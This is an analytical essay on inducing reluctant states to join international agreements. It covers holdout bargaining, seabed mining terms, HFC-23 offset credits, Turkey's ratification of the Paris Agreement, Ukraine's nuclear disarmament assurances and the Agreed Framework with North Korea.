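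The Cali Fund had received $1,000 by the end of 2025, according to its *Consolidated Annual Financial Report 2025* (2026). By 20 October 2026 the total was $7,085, from two British companies and one Belgian one, with another $3,571 pledged. The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026) gives several explanations. Contributions are voluntary, and a company that pays puts itself at a disadvantage to competitors that do not. An adviser at the campaign group Plant-for-the-Planet said that no country had a law encouraging contributions, or was even discussing one. Companies also worry that, after paying the fund, they will have to pay individual countries for the same data.

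The last complaint is reasonable, but it cannot explain why almost nobody has paid even a small amount. Free-riding is a better explanation, because the databases stay open to companies that pay nothing, so no benefit is reserved for members.

Governments discussed the fund at the convention's meeting in Yerevan, which ended on 31 October 2026. The president's draft decision, in CBD's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, kept both rates indicative, set up a working group to report to the next meeting, and supported temporary certificates for companies that contribute. It also included a formula for dividing the money before that meeting, with half going to the needs of indigenous peoples and local communities, but only if the fund reached $150 million, about 21,000 times what it had received. Countries approved all the main negotiating texts in Yerevan, according to Carbon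 Brief's *COP17* (2026), and will meet again in Quito in 2028.

### Vaccines in exchange for pathogens

Benefit-sharing has worked better for influenza. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to World Health Organization (WHO) laboratories because companies were using such samples to make vaccines it could not afford. WHO members responded in 2011 with a framework for sharing flu viruses. Manufacturers that want viruses from WHO's network must sign contracts promising vaccines, drugs or other help in a pandemic, and companies that use the network also contribute to its costs. The target for those contributions is $28 million a year, more than four times what countries have reported under Nagoya.

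The difference is that flu vaccine makers need new viruses regularly and have usually obtained them from a single network. WHO can therefore withhold the viruses from companies that refuse to sign.

The Pandemic Agreement, which WHO members adopted in May 2025, would extend this exchange to other dangerous pathogens. During a pandemic, participating manufacturers would aim to give WHO access to 20% of their vaccines, drugs and tests as they made them. They would donate at least half of that share and offer the rest at affordable prices, according to the Lowy Institute's *World Health Assembly adopts historic pandemic agreement*. The *Governing Pandemics Snapshot* (2025) lists a fixed share of production among developing countries' key requests.

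They got less on technology. Countries with large drug industries rejected compulsory transfers, and Dawn reported that negotiators got around the dispute by adding the words "mutually agreed". In the text published by WHO (2025), that phrase means "willingly undertaken", so a company can refuse. The United States has stayed out anyway. Its health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., told the assembly that "we're not going to participate in that", according to UN Geneva's *Nations adopt historic pledge to guard against future pandemics* (2025).

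The agreement cannot open for signature until members adopt an annex setting out how the exchange will work, and it then needs 60 ratifications. They missed their first deadline, in May 2026, and gave themselves another year. Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, describes the two main proposals:

- The African countries want provider states to keep control of samples and raw data. Companies would have to accept binding obligations early, before they got access.
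- The EU wants to connect existing laboratories and databases under common rules, with different kinds of access for different users.

Both proposals include binding contracts, but *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that the EU opposes the standard contracts that developing countries want. According to Buder, the EU and other industrialized countries object to imposing the full requirements on every user from the earliest stages of research, because they think this would slow research and drive companies out of the system. In December 2025, more than 80 states had submitted draft contracts that would tie access to enforceable obligations from the start.

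The developing countries have the better case on timing. A government that hands over a new virus has little left to bargain with, especially once the sequence is online. The Cali Fund's low receipts also suggest that asking companies to pay later works poorly. But the EU's concern about small laboratories is fair, and contracts could address it by requiring payment only once there is a product to sell. Members were still negotiating in November 2026, when WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gave May 2027 as the target.

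### The seabed promise of 1982

In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the UN, proposed treating the seabed beyond national waters as the common heritage of mankind. Parts of this seabed are covered with nodules, potato-sized lumps rich in manganese, nickel, copper and cobalt. Forecasters in the 1970s expected a large mining industry to develop soon. Only a few rich countries had companies that might be able to mine the nodules, while developing countries had most of the votes in the negotiations.

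The Law of the Sea Convention created an International Seabed Authority to license the mining and a company, the Enterprise, to mine on the authority's behalf. The terms for private miners were demanding:

- Each applicant had to propose two sites of similar value. The authority would keep one for the Enterprise or developing countries.
- A miner owed $1 million a year before production started. It could then pay 5% of the value of its metals for ten years and 12% after that, or a lower charge plus a share of its profits.
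- If the Enterprise could not buy suitable technology on the open market, miners had to sell it theirs on fair commercial terms. Developing countries planning to mine a reserved site had a similar right.
- Member states had to help finance the Enterprise's first mine with interest-free loans and loan guarantees.
- The authority would limit production to protect countries that mined the same metals on land.

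The owner of a mine selling $500 million of metals a year would have paid $25 million a year at first and $60 million a year later, while also equipping a competitor.

The conference adopted the convention in April 1982 by 130 votes to four, with 17 abstentions. The United States voted against it, and in July President Ronald Reagan announced that he would not sign. He objected to the compulsory sale of technology, the production limits, and decision-making rules that he thought gave the United States too little influence. He also objected that members could later change the mining rules without American consent. Britain and West Germany did not sign either. France, Japan and the Soviet Union signed but did not ratify. Several industrial states passed their own seabed mining laws and agreed not to license overlapping claims.

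The convention also covered navigation, fishing and coastal waters, and many negotiators expected the maritime powers to accept the mining terms in exchange for the rest. But in 1983 Reagan declared that the United States would follow the convention's navigation rules as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty. He also claimed a 200-mile economic zone of the kind the convention allowed. The linkage failed because the United States could get most of what it wanted without joining.

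### What the 1994 agreement changed

By 1990 metal prices were disappointing and mining looked decades away. That year the UN secretary-general, Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, began informal talks on revising the terms. The convention received its sixtieth ratification in November 1993, so it would take effect a year later. Iceland was almost the only Western industrial state to have ratified, so developing countries would have had to pay for most of the new authority themselves.

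In July 1994 the UN General Assembly adopted an agreement that rewrote the mining terms by 121 votes to none, with seven abstentions.

| | 1982 convention | 1994 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Compulsory sale in some cases | Open market or joint ventures; the authority can ask for help |
| Payments | Rates fixed in the treaty | Rates set later, comparable to those for mining on land |
| Fee before production | $1 million a year | None |
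| The Enterprise | Members help finance its first mine | No duty to finance it; begins with joint ventures |
| Production limits | Yes | None |
| Changes to the mining system | Three-quarters of members could eventually bind the rest | This power removed |

The agreement also let groups of states with particular interests, such as the largest consumers and investors, block decisions in the authority's council. If the United States joined, it would have a reserved seat on the council. Developing countries kept the reserved sites and the principle that miners would pay the authority.

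Germany joined in 1994, Italy in 1995, France, Japan and China in 1996, and Russia and Britain in 1997. The convention now has about 170 parties. Turkey and Venezuela, which had also voted against it in 1982, stayed out largely because of disputes over maritime boundaries.

The United States signed the 1994 agreement but never joined the convention. The Senate's foreign relations committee approved the convention in 2004 and 2007, but the full Senate did not vote on it. In 2012, 34 senators declared their opposition, enough to prevent the two-thirds majority needed to approve it. Some senators still objected to paying royalties to an international body, so even the softer terms failed to bring in the state that the founders had most wanted to satisfy.

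For the other industrial states, the share of income was probably not the main obstacle. They joined once the authority could no longer force miners to sell technology or make members finance the Enterprise, even though it could still charge royalties. The new voting rules also helped. These terms all changed together, after the Cold War had ended and governments had become more favorable to markets, so nobody can say which change mattered most.

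The fall in expected income also made agreement easier. In the earlier formula, p and V had both shrunk, so developing countries gave up less by accepting a smaller r, and rich states had less reason to fear royalties that might never come due.

No company had begun commercial mining by the end of 2025, and the authority was still negotiating the royalty rate. In April 2025 President Donald Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for mining the international seabed under a 1980 American law. Within days, The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied through its American subsidiary. Other subsidiaries, sponsored by Nauru and Tonga, already held exploration contracts from the authority for sites originally reserved for developing countries.

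## Holding out for a larger offer

A holdout is a state that might gain from joining a regime but delays in order to get a better offer. The industrial states that refused the 1982 seabed terms got better ones in 1994, while the developing countries that had ratified early lost much of what they had signed up for. Many of the states that waited had real objections and were not holding out in this sense, but they still benefited from waiting.

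### The range of possible payments

Suppose a treaty is worth 100 to its founders, but only if one more state joins, and joining costs that state 10. Any payment between 10 and 100 leaves both sides better off than having no treaty. The founders would like to pay 11 and the state would like to get 99. If they split the joint gain of 90 equally, the payment is 55, but neither side has to accept an equal split.

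The payment depends partly on how much each side loses by waiting. In a model that the economist Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982, two sides take turns making offers, and each refusal shrinks the value of a deal. If each round of delay reduces that value by 5% for both sides and the founders make the first offer, they pay about 54. If the value falls by 10% a round for the founders and still only 5% for the state, they pay about 69. Founders who announce that they must finish before a summit therefore raise the amount they will have to pay.

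Other circumstances change the most that the founders would pay.

| Circumstance | Highest payment |
|---|---|
| The founders need this state and no other will do | 100 |
| The treaty would be worth 60 to them without it | 40 |
| Another state could take its place at a cost of 30 | About 30 |
| Four earlier joiners got 10 each, with a promise to match any better deal | 28 |

In the last case, a payment of 28 costs the founders 28 plus another 18 for each of the four earlier joiners, or 100 in total.

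Several holdouts can also prevent a treaty when a single holdout would only have raised its price. If the founders need two states to join and each insists on 60, the founders would have to pay 120 for a treaty worth 100 to them.

Delay is risky for the holdout too. Suppose the founders offer a state 20 now, for a net gain of 10, and it hopes to get 40 next year, for a net gain of 30. If waiting will bring either the 40 or nothing, the state should wait only when its chance of getting the 40 is better than one in three. If late joiners also lose privileges worth 10, the chance must be better than one in two. But if the founders keep the original offer open, the state risks only a year's delay, and even a small chance of a better offer can make waiting worthwhile.

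The founders also have to believe the refusal. They will if the state would lose little by staying out, or if someone other than its government can block ratification. A government facing a hostile parliament can truthfully say that it cannot accept less, which can strengthen its position in the negotiations. China and India could credibly refuse in 1989 because they made their own CFCs. Russia could do so after 2001 because the Kyoto Protocol offered it little money and could not take effect without it.

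### Turkey and the Paris Agreement

Turkey signed the Paris Agreement in April 2016 but did not ratify it for more than five years, objecting to being classed as a developed country. The 1992 climate convention had listed Turkey in Annex I with the other industrialized countries because it was an early member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. In 2001 the convention's members took Turkey off a second list, of countries that must help pay for others' climate efforts, but left it in Annex I.

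Turkey wanted to be classed as a developing country, which would have meant milder expectations about cutting emissions and access to financial support, according to DW's *Turkey ratifies Paris climate change agreement* (2021). Its case had some merit, since South Korea and Qatar are richer than Turkey and are not in Annex I.

However, Turkey had little power to delay the agreement, which took effect without it in November 2016. Turkey produces only about 1% of the world's emissions. It also lost little by delaying, because the agreement had no penalty for staying out. Both sides were therefore able to wait for five years.

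On 21 September 2021 President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan told the UN General Assembly that Turkey had not ratified the Paris Agreement because it shared out responsibilities unfairly, but that parliament would now vote on it. On 6 October all 353 members who voted were in favor. They also issued a statement rejecting developed-country status, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *Turkey finally ratifies Paris Agreement rejects developed nation status* (2021). Turkey was still in Annex I of the UN climate convention when it ratified, and Enerdata's *Turkey officially ratifies the Paris Agreement on climate change* reports that Turkey asked the convention's secretariat to remove it from the annex.

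A week after the vote, Reuters cited sources who expected Turkey to receive loans of €2 billion from the World Bank, up to €1 billion from France and just over €200 million from Germany, whether or not Turkey's status changed (Thomson Reuters Foundation, 2021). Later that month Erdoğan said Turkey had signed a memorandum for $3.157 billion after talks that had gone on for some time (Zawya, *Erdogan says Turkey signed $3.2bln green climate fund deal*). The World Bank also gives a figure of $3.2 billion in *Towards a Greener and More Resilient Türkiye*. The amounts Reuters reported add up to about the same number, so they may have been in dollars rather than euros.

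The most direct evidence of an exchange comes from the Turkish news site T24. According to Duvar English's *$3 billion loan behind Erdoğan’s new support for Paris Climate Agreement*, T24 reported before the vote that the lenders had promised low-interest loans in return for ratification. However, T24 described the $3 billion as annual, which does not match the other accounts.

The loans were worth much less to Turkey than $3.2 billion, because it has to pay them back. If they saved Turkey three percentage points of interest, the benefit would be about $95 million a year while the whole sum was outstanding. The World Bank was already a large lender to Turkey and might have lent some of the money anyway. That part would not count as an inducement.

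Turkey had other reasons to act in 2021. The Middle East Institute's *Five years on, Turkey finally ratifies the Paris Agreement* points to that summer's floods and record wildfires, and to the UN climate summit a few weeks after ratification. Turkey was by then the only G20 country that had not ratified. In July the EU, which buys about two-fifths of Turkey's exports, had also proposed a charge on carbon-heavy imports.

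The loans probably helped decide when Turkey ratified, and they gave Erdoğan something to show for the wait. They were probably not the only reason, because staying out had also become more awkward for other reasons. Turkey accepted money without the status it had demanded for years, which suggests that access to finance was a large part of what it wanted. However, it kept its objection on record, and the status could still be valuable in later negotiations.

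### HFC-23: when payment exceeds the cost

Unlike Turkey, which had little power over the founders, the factories that made HFC-23 had a great deal of power over the people paying them. HFC-23 is a waste gas from making the refrigerant HCFC-22. Over a century, a tonne of it warms the climate as much as 14,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and burning it is cheap.

Kyoto's Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) let projects in developing countries earn a credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in other gases, that they kept out of the air. Industrialized countries and their companies bought the credits to cover their own emissions. Destroying one tonne of the gas HFC-23 earned 11,700 credits, based on the estimate of its warming effect used at the time. Nineteen HFC-23 projects registered, eleven of them in China and five in India.

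In *China's greenhouse gas vent threat in bid to extort billions*, the campaign group EIA, which opposed these credits, put the cost of destroying HFC-23 at €0.17 per credit and the average price at €12. At those figures, a factory spent about €2,000 to destroy a tonne of the gas and sold the credits for €140,000. Factories often got less than the average price. The CDM Meth Panel, a technical panel, used about $7 as the going rate for credits bought directly from HFC-23 projects, which was still roughly 30 times the cost.

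The credits became more valuable than the product. India's largest HCFC-22 producer reported $187 million from credits in its 2012 financial year and $15.5 million from refrigerants, according to EIA's *Unchecked* (2024). China's government took 65% of its companies' credit revenue in tax, which gave it a large stake in the scheme too.

#### What the factories did

The scheme capped how much of each factory's output could earn credits. In 2010 the panel reported that twelve plants stopped production when they reached the cap. *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Schneider 2011) found that factories made significantly less HFC-23 when they could not claim credits for it. One shut down while ineligible and restarted when it could earn credits. In Russia, which had a similar scheme, one factory's waste rose from about 1% of its output to more than 4% after a limit on credits ended.

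The scheme seems to have paid companies to create pollution, but its overall effect on emissions is less certain, because the fixed caps also left some real reductions without credits (Munnings, Leard and Bento 2016, *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects*). In the paper's middle scenario for twelve projects, factories got credits for 5,926 tonnes of HFC-23 that they would not have emitted even without the scheme, and no credits for 5,941 tonnes that they did prevent, so the two almost cancel out. The result depends on how fast emissions would have grown without the scheme, and the other scenarios range from a net increase of about 8,000 tonnes to a net reduction of 34,000. These estimates don't change the finding that buyers paid far more than the cost.

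#### Why the payers found it hard to refuse

Calel (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, explains the problem as a game in which a company first decides whether to produce, and then the CDM's board decides whether to issue credits. Suppose the company's factory would lose money without credits. It would emit 100 units if it vented its gas and 5 if it destroyed the gas.

The board would prefer that the factory never opened, and it may announce that it will refuse credits. But once the factory is running, emissions will be 100 if the board refuses and 5 if it pays, so it pays. The company expects this, so it opens the factory. Emissions end up at 5 instead of zero, even though the board knew all the facts. Repeating the game does not help, because companies do best by always producing.

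The model fits extra production at existing factories better than new construction, because the CDM excluded factories that had not operated for at least three years by the end of 2004. Calel concludes that the board needs some way to bind itself to refuse. Failing that, he suggests paying for the destruction directly through a multilateral fund.

#### The EU's ban and the threats to vent

The EU, the main buyer, bound itself that June by adopting *Commission Regulation (EU) No 550/2011* (2011), which banned HFC-23 credits from its carbon market from 1 January 2013. Until 30 April 2013, companies could still use credits for pre-2013 reductions to cover their 2012 emissions. The European Commission reasoned that the high returns encouraged production of HCFC-22, which the EU was paying through the ozone fund to phase out. It also argued that most projects were in countries that could afford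 such cheap reductions, and that the factories' past profits should cover the cost.

Xie Fei, an official at the Chinese fund that collected the tax on credits, had objected as soon as the Commission proposed the ban. He called for "consistency and fairness" in European policy (Lan 2010, *Proposed ban on carbon credits 'will hurt'*). In November 2011 he went further, telling Bloomberg: "If there's no trading of credits, they'll stop incinerating the gases." He said nearly all the big Chinese producers had told him so and that they could not bear the cost.

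EIA called this blackmail. Meng reports in *Struggle over “super” greenhouse gas* that Xie denied making a threat and said he had only passed on the companies' views. Xie asked why a company would destroy the gas if it was neither paid nor legally required to. An EIA campaigner answered that China's credits were worth more than €1.6 billion even at that month's record low price, while destroying the gas had cost about €43.5 million.

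After the ban, some factories did what Xie had predicted. *Increase in global emissions of HFC-23 despite near-total expected reductions* (Stanley, Say and colleagues, 2020) uses air measurements to estimate that world emissions rose from 9,600 tonnes in 2009 to 14,500 in 2014. It attributes the later part of this rise to new factories and to other factories switching off only some of the equipment they had installed for the credits. India let its producers vent the gas until October 2016.

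Governments then found much cheaper ways to control HFC-23. China paid its producers 4 yuan (about €0.50) per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2014 and cut this to 1 yuan by 2019. It stopped the subsidy in 2020 and banned direct emissions in September 2021, according to IGSD's *HFC-23 and China Policy Brief* (2024). India simply ordered its five producers to capture and burn the gas. In 2021 the ozone fund gave Mexico $3.8 million to control HFC-23 at a factory that had earned about $136 million from credits between 2006 and 2011.

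The orders have not ended HFC-23 emissions. *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment* (Adam, Western and colleagues, 2024) estimates them at 14,000 tonnes in 2023, below the 2019 peak but five times what governments had reported for 2021. Part of the excess came from eastern China.

### Strategy, poverty or principle

Public statements reveal little about why a state is refusing. A state holding out for a larger offer has good reason to plead poverty or injustice, because it would lose its bargaining power if it admitted that it would accept less. A state that really is poor, or that objects on principle, would say much the same things. Xie's remark, for example, could have been either a forecast or a threat.

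Founders learn more by changing the offer and watching what happens.

| What the founders do | Holdout | State that cannot pay | State that objects on principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer its full, audited cost | Asks for more | Accepts | Refuses |
| Offer a larger sum | Accepts at some point | Accepts | Refuses |
| Change the rule it objects to, without money | Finds another objection | Still cannot join | Joins |
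| Prepare to start without it | Lowers its price | Still cannot join | Stays out |

These tests can mislead. EIA says that in 2009 and 2010 China blocked a North American proposal to pay the actual cost of destroying HFC-23 at factories outside the CDM. A government that turns down payment of its full costs does not look short of money, and a cost-based price at those factories would have made the price paid under the CDM hard to defend. But China and India also argued at the time that HFCs belonged under the climate convention, not the ozone treaty, so China had another reason to object.

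A state can also have several motives. Turkey had a reasonable complaint about its status, but it accepted loans without getting that status changed. A late reward doesn't prove that a state was waiting for it. India got its nuclear exemption after refusing the Non-Proliferation Treaty for forty years, but it had refused because of China's bomb and concern for its own security.

How a state has behaved is often better evidence than the reason it gives. Turkey's parliament approved the agreement unanimously once the government asked it to, so domestic opposition had not been the obstacle. China's later subsidy and ban show that it could afford to deal with HFC-23, whatever its companies had told Xie.

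### Rules that make holding out less profitable

Founders can pay every state by the same formula, so that there is nothing to haggle over. The ozone fund's rule of agreed incremental cost would pay 10 to the state in the first example, however long it waited. NRDC's *The Curious Case of HFC-23* proposed the same rule for factories outside the CDM, along with compulsory destruction of the gas. Somebody has to audit the costs, though, because applicants will exaggerate them. The formula also has to follow cost, which the CDM's did not, because it gave one credit per tonne and the carbon market set the price of a credit.

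A promise to give earlier joiners any better deal offered later strengthens the founders' refusal to pay more, since they must then make each concession several times over. But the promise can also prevent a deal the founders want. With the four earlier joiners in the table, the founders can pay the last state at most 28. If joining really costs that state 30, the founders lose the treaty, even though they would gladly have paid the state 30 without the promise.

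With a closing date, a state that waits may lose the offer. The date works only if the founders would really exclude a state that missed it, and states that know the founders need them will expect an extension. A strict date can also exclude applicants the regime should cover. The Clean Development Mechanism's cut-off kept companies from building factories to earn credits, but by 2011 about half of China's HCFC-22 production was ineligible, and the Environmental Investigation Agency estimated that China was venting at least as much of the by-product HFC-23 as it destroyed.

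Founding-member privileges reward early joiners without threatening to exclude anyone. China used both a deadline and privileges for the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, a development lender. States that applied by 31 March 2015 could help write its rules, and each founding member received 600 extra votes. Britain applied less than three weeks before the deadline, Germany, France and Italy soon followed, and the bank ended up with 57 founding members. The United States and Japan stayed out, so the privileges did not overcome rivalry. The privileges also put states that join later at a lasting disadvantage, because others wrote the rules and hold more votes, which may be why those states hesitated in the first place.

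An entry-into-force threshold, the number or weight of ratifications a treaty needs before it binds anyone, can give one state a veto by accident. Kyoto's 55% emissions threshold gave Russia a veto after the United States withdrew. A 45% threshold would not have, because the remaining countries could have reached it without Russia. Paris required 55 countries with 55% of world emissions. China and the United States, the two largest emitters, had about 38% between them, so the agreement could have taken effect even if both had refused.

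With a low threshold, however, states may refuse to ratify because the treaty could bind them before enough others have joined. In the earlier example of ten states, the first two members lose by cutting pollution until a third joins. Founders need a threshold high enough to protect early members, but low enough to be reached without the largest state.

The founders can reduce a holdout's price most directly by starting without it. If the treaty is worth 100 with that state and 60 without it, they will pay at most 40 to bring it in, and they can wait for it to accept less. Until it joins, they lose that 40, and the state may benefit from their efforts for free or take business from their companies. The founders must also be willing to go ahead despite such losses. When the EU stopped buying HFC-23 credits, it accepted that factories might vent the gas, and some of them did.

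## Whether promised inducements are delivered

When a reluctant state accepts the founders' offer, neither side can be sure the other will keep its promises. Most inducements are promises about the future, and each side can gain by breaking its promise once the other has kept its own.

### Who goes first

Suppose joining a treaty costs a state 10 and the founders promise it 15. If the state complies first, the founders already have what they wanted and can save 15 by not paying. If the founders pay first, the state can keep the 15 and save 10 by not complying. Both sides want the exchange, but neither is safe going first, which economists call a commitment problem.

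Founders must promise more when a state doubts that they will pay. If the state sees only a 60% chance of being paid, a promise of 15 is worth 9 to it, which is less than the cost of joining. The founders would have to promise almost 17 to make joining worthwhile. Even honest founders would have to promise this much, because the state cannot tell in advance that they are honest.

Splitting the exchange into ten steps reduces the amount at risk at any one time to 1 for the state and 1.5 for the founders. It also deters cheating, because whoever cheats loses the benefits of the remaining steps. This deterrent is absent at the last step, so it helps if the two sides expect to need each other afterwards. Some commitments, such as ratifying a treaty, cannot be divided into steps the way handing over weapons can.

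### What the founders can take back

| Inducement | What the founders can still withdraw |
|---|---|
| Cash or training already delivered | Almost nothing |
| A reactor that runs on imported fuel | The fuel |
| A tariff cut | All future savings, after a legal procedure |
| Yearly grants | All future payments, often by leaving them out of a budget |
| A promise of protection | All of it, at the moment the state needs it |

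An inducement that is easy to withdraw protects the founders against a member that cheats, but an honest member risks losing it too. This risk is greatest with security promises, which are very easy to make but may require going to war to keep. Vague promises, like Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), can also disappoint members for decades without anyone clearly breaking them.

### Ukraine's bargain of 1994

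When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine was left with the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal. The United States and Russia wanted the warheads moved to Russia and wanted Ukraine to join the NPT as a non-nuclear state. *The Trilateral Process* (Pifer 2011) is a detailed history of the talks by an American diplomat who took part in them.

| What Ukraine gave up | What it got in return |
|---|---|
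| About 1,900 long-range warheads | Reactor fuel containing an equivalent amount of uranium, less processing costs |
| About 2,500 short-range warheads, already in Russia by mid-1992 | $400–520 million off its energy debt to Russia |
| 176 missiles and 44 bombers | At least $175 million in American aid for dismantling |
| The option of being a nuclear power | Written security assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain |

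Officials valued Ukraine's share of the uranium at about $1 billion, according to Deseret News' *3-way pact sets stage for Ukraine disarmament*.

The negotiators split the exchange of warheads for fuel into steps. The *January 14 Trilateral Statement* (1994) gave Russia ten months to deliver fuel containing 100 tons of low-enriched uranium, and gave Ukraine the same ten months to hand over at least 200 warheads. Russia's atomic ministry could not afford to start, so the United States advanced it $60 million. Russian and Ukrainian officials then agreed on monthly schedules. The first 60 warheads left in March 1994. Ukraine complained that Russia was slow, but by April it was receiving fuel. Ukrainian experts could watch Russia take the warheads apart to check that it did not reuse them.

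Two of the promises were secret. Ukraine promised in a private letter to finish removing the warheads by 1 June 1996, and it met that date. It kept the date secret because the speed of the handover was unpopular at home. Russia also promised the debt relief in a letter, because it feared that other former Soviet republics would demand the same.

The assurances came in December 1994, when Ukraine joined the NPT. In the Budapest Memorandum, formally the *Memorandum on security assurances in connection with Ukraine's accession to the Treaty* (1994), Russia, the United States and Britain made six commitments:

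1. To respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders.
2. Not to use or threaten force against it, except in self-defence or as the UN Charter allows.
3. Not to use economic coercion to gain advantages over it.
4. To seek help for it from the UN Security Council if anyone attacked or threatened it with nuclear weapons.
5. Not to use nuclear weapons against it unless it attacked them or their allies alongside a nuclear power.
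6. To consult, together with Ukraine, if questions arose about these commitments.

None of these obliges anyone to defend Ukraine. The fourth applies only to nuclear aggression, and Russia can veto Security Council action. In July 1993 Ukraine had asked for a treaty with security guarantees, but American officials refused because they did not want a legal commitment that needed the Senate's consent. They used the word "assurance" because "guarantee" suggested the kind of promise the United States makes to its NATO allies. Ukrainian and Russian use one word for both, so the Americans stated for the record that the word meant "assurance", and the other two delegations agreed.

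#### What happened in 2014 and 2022

Russia seized Crimea in early 2014, then fought in eastern Ukraine, and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. The duty to consult failed almost at once. The American, British and Ukrainian foreign ministers met in Paris on 5 March 2014, but their Russian counterpart, Sergei Lavrov, did not attend, although he was in the city. Brookings' *Honoring Neither the Letter Nor the Law* reports that Russian officials said they had not signed the memorandum with the government then in power in Kyiv.

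Russia denies that it broke the Budapest Memorandum. The Russian Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2014) argued that Crimeans had chosen to leave, and that Russia had never promised to force part of Ukraine to stay. *Mr. Lavrov, Russia, and the Budapest Memorandum* (Brookings, 2016) reports that Lavrov went further in 2016, saying that the memorandum contained "only one obligation", not to use nuclear weapons. That contradicts his own ministry's statement, which referred to "all the other obligations" in the memorandum. Both defences are inconsistent with the memorandum's first two commitments.

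It is harder to say whether the United States and Britain kept their promises. *Budapest Memorandum Myths* (2024), published by CISAC, a research centre at Stanford, maintains that they did. American negotiators had told Ukraine that the United States would respond to a violation, but not with troops, and the United States gave Ukraine well over $100 billion in the three years to 2024. But Pifer told Newsweek that the negotiators never discussed that response in detail because they were dealing with Boris Yeltsin, who accepted Ukraine's borders (Averre (2026), in *Clinton Trusted Russia on Ukraine. Trump Can't Make Same Mistake with Putin*). Ukraine's foreign ministry has called the memorandum "a monument to short-sightedness" (Ukrinform, *Ukrainian Foreign Ministry sees NATO membership as only security guarantee for Ukraine*).

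The American reading of the wording is right, but the exchange was still lopsided, because Ukraine gave up the warheads for good by 1996 in return for promises it would have to rely on indefinitely. Ukraine may not have been able to get more, because most of the plants that could maintain the warheads were in Russia and Ukrainian officials had concluded that they could not afford to build their own. Leonid Kuchma, who signed for Ukraine, told Newsweek that any new arrangement must specify "exactly who does what" in each situation. In November 2026 the United States said it would consider a guarantee passed by Congress, but Ukraine had not yet seen a written commitment (Zoria 2026, *Washington now says it would consider a NATO-style guarantee for Ukraine*).

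### Reactors and oil for North Korea

North Korea was already in the NPT but announced in 1993 that it would leave. The Agreed Framework, which it signed with the United States in October 1994, offered it energy in return for staying in the treaty and freezing its plutonium production.

| Promise | What happened |
|---|---|
| Two 1,000-megawatt reactors, the first due in 2003 | Builders poured the first concrete in August 2002 and never finished |
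| 500,000 tons of fuel oil a year until the first reactor was ready | Irregular for three years, then steadier until November 2002 |
| Steps towards normal relations | The United States eased some sanctions in 2000 |
| North Korea freezes its plutonium plants | It did so until December 2002 |
| North Korea moves towards a peninsula without nuclear weapons | It secretly worked on enriching uranium |

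The United States made the promises but expected others to pay for most of them. It paid only for oil and for running KEDO, the international consortium that carried out the deal. South Korea and Japan were to cover most of the reactors' estimated cost of $4 billion. By April 1997 they had contributed about $38 million, half of it as collateral for loans to buy oil, according to the audit office of the US Congress (GAO 1997).

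KEDO soon ran short of money. In the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 105-652*, the chairman said it was $47 million in debt and behind on oil deliveries, and that North Korea had responded by starting maintenance at its closed plutonium plant. From 1998, Congress also made the president certify progress in talks with North Korea before releasing money for KEDO. Most of the oil still arrived. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1999) reported that 1.9 million tons had been delivered by July 1999, about four-fifths of what the full yearly rate would have supplied since the signing. Meters at seven power and heating plants tracked the oil's use, though power cuts interfered with them. American officials thought North Korea had diverted perhaps 5% of it.

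The order of steps made the delays worse. North Korea didn't have to accept full inspections until much of the reactor project was complete, but it had to accept them before the key nuclear parts arrived. Inspectors expected to need three or four years, so waiting until that point to start would delay the reactors further. Without these inspections, nobody could check whether North Korea had hidden plutonium from earlier years. The CIA suspected that it had enough for one or two bombs.

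In October 2002 American officials said North Korea had admitted to a uranium-enrichment programme. KEDO stopped the oil shipments the next month. North Korea announced in December that it would restart its plutonium plants, expelled the inspectors, and in January 2003 declared it was leaving the NPT. It tested a bomb in 2006.

Both sides had broken their commitments, though not equally. The Americans and their partners were late in delivering what they had promised, while North Korea was secretly working on uranium enrichment, another route to a bomb. Some American officials also wanted the deal to end. John Bolton, then a senior State Department official, later called the intelligence on enrichment "the hammer I had been looking for", according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance*.

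The deal did delay North Korea's nuclear program. Thomas Hubbard, a former American ambassador to South Korea, estimated that without it North Korea could have had as many as 100 nuclear weapons by 2003. That is a diplomat's upper limit, but inspectors could see that the plutonium freeze was real. Because the deal only froze the plutonium plants, North Korea could restart them to punish late payment, an option Ukraine gave up with its warheads. The plants also gave North Korea a quick way out of the deal.

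### The $100 billion climate promise

At the Copenhagen climate summit in 2009, rich countries set a goal of mobilizing $100 billion a year for developing countries by 2020, as part of a deal in which the recipients would act to limit their own emissions. The money could come from public or private sources, and no country had to provide a particular share.

The OECD produces the totals that donor governments use. Oxfam, an anti-poverty charity, recalculates them.

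| Year | OECD total | Oxfam's estimate of its real value |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $83 billion | $21–24.5 billion |
| 2022 | $116 billion | $28–35 billion |

Donors therefore reached the goal two years late by the official count, but were not close by Oxfam's. The two counts differ mainly in how they treat loans, which made up about 70% of the public money in 2022. If a country borrows $100 million on terms that save it $20 million, the OECD counts $100 million and Oxfam counts roughly $20 million. Oxfam also leaves out private investment and counts only part of the money for projects in which climate is a minor aim. India's finance ministry was even more critical of an early OECD estimate of $57 billion a year for 2013–14. It accepted only the $2.2 billion that dedicated climate funds had paid out.

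The OECD's method fits the wording of the promise, which allowed funding from almost any source. But as with Turkey's loans, Oxfam's figure is closer to what matters for the joining condition. The 2009 text did not define what counted, so the donors could claim success and the recipients could feel cheated.

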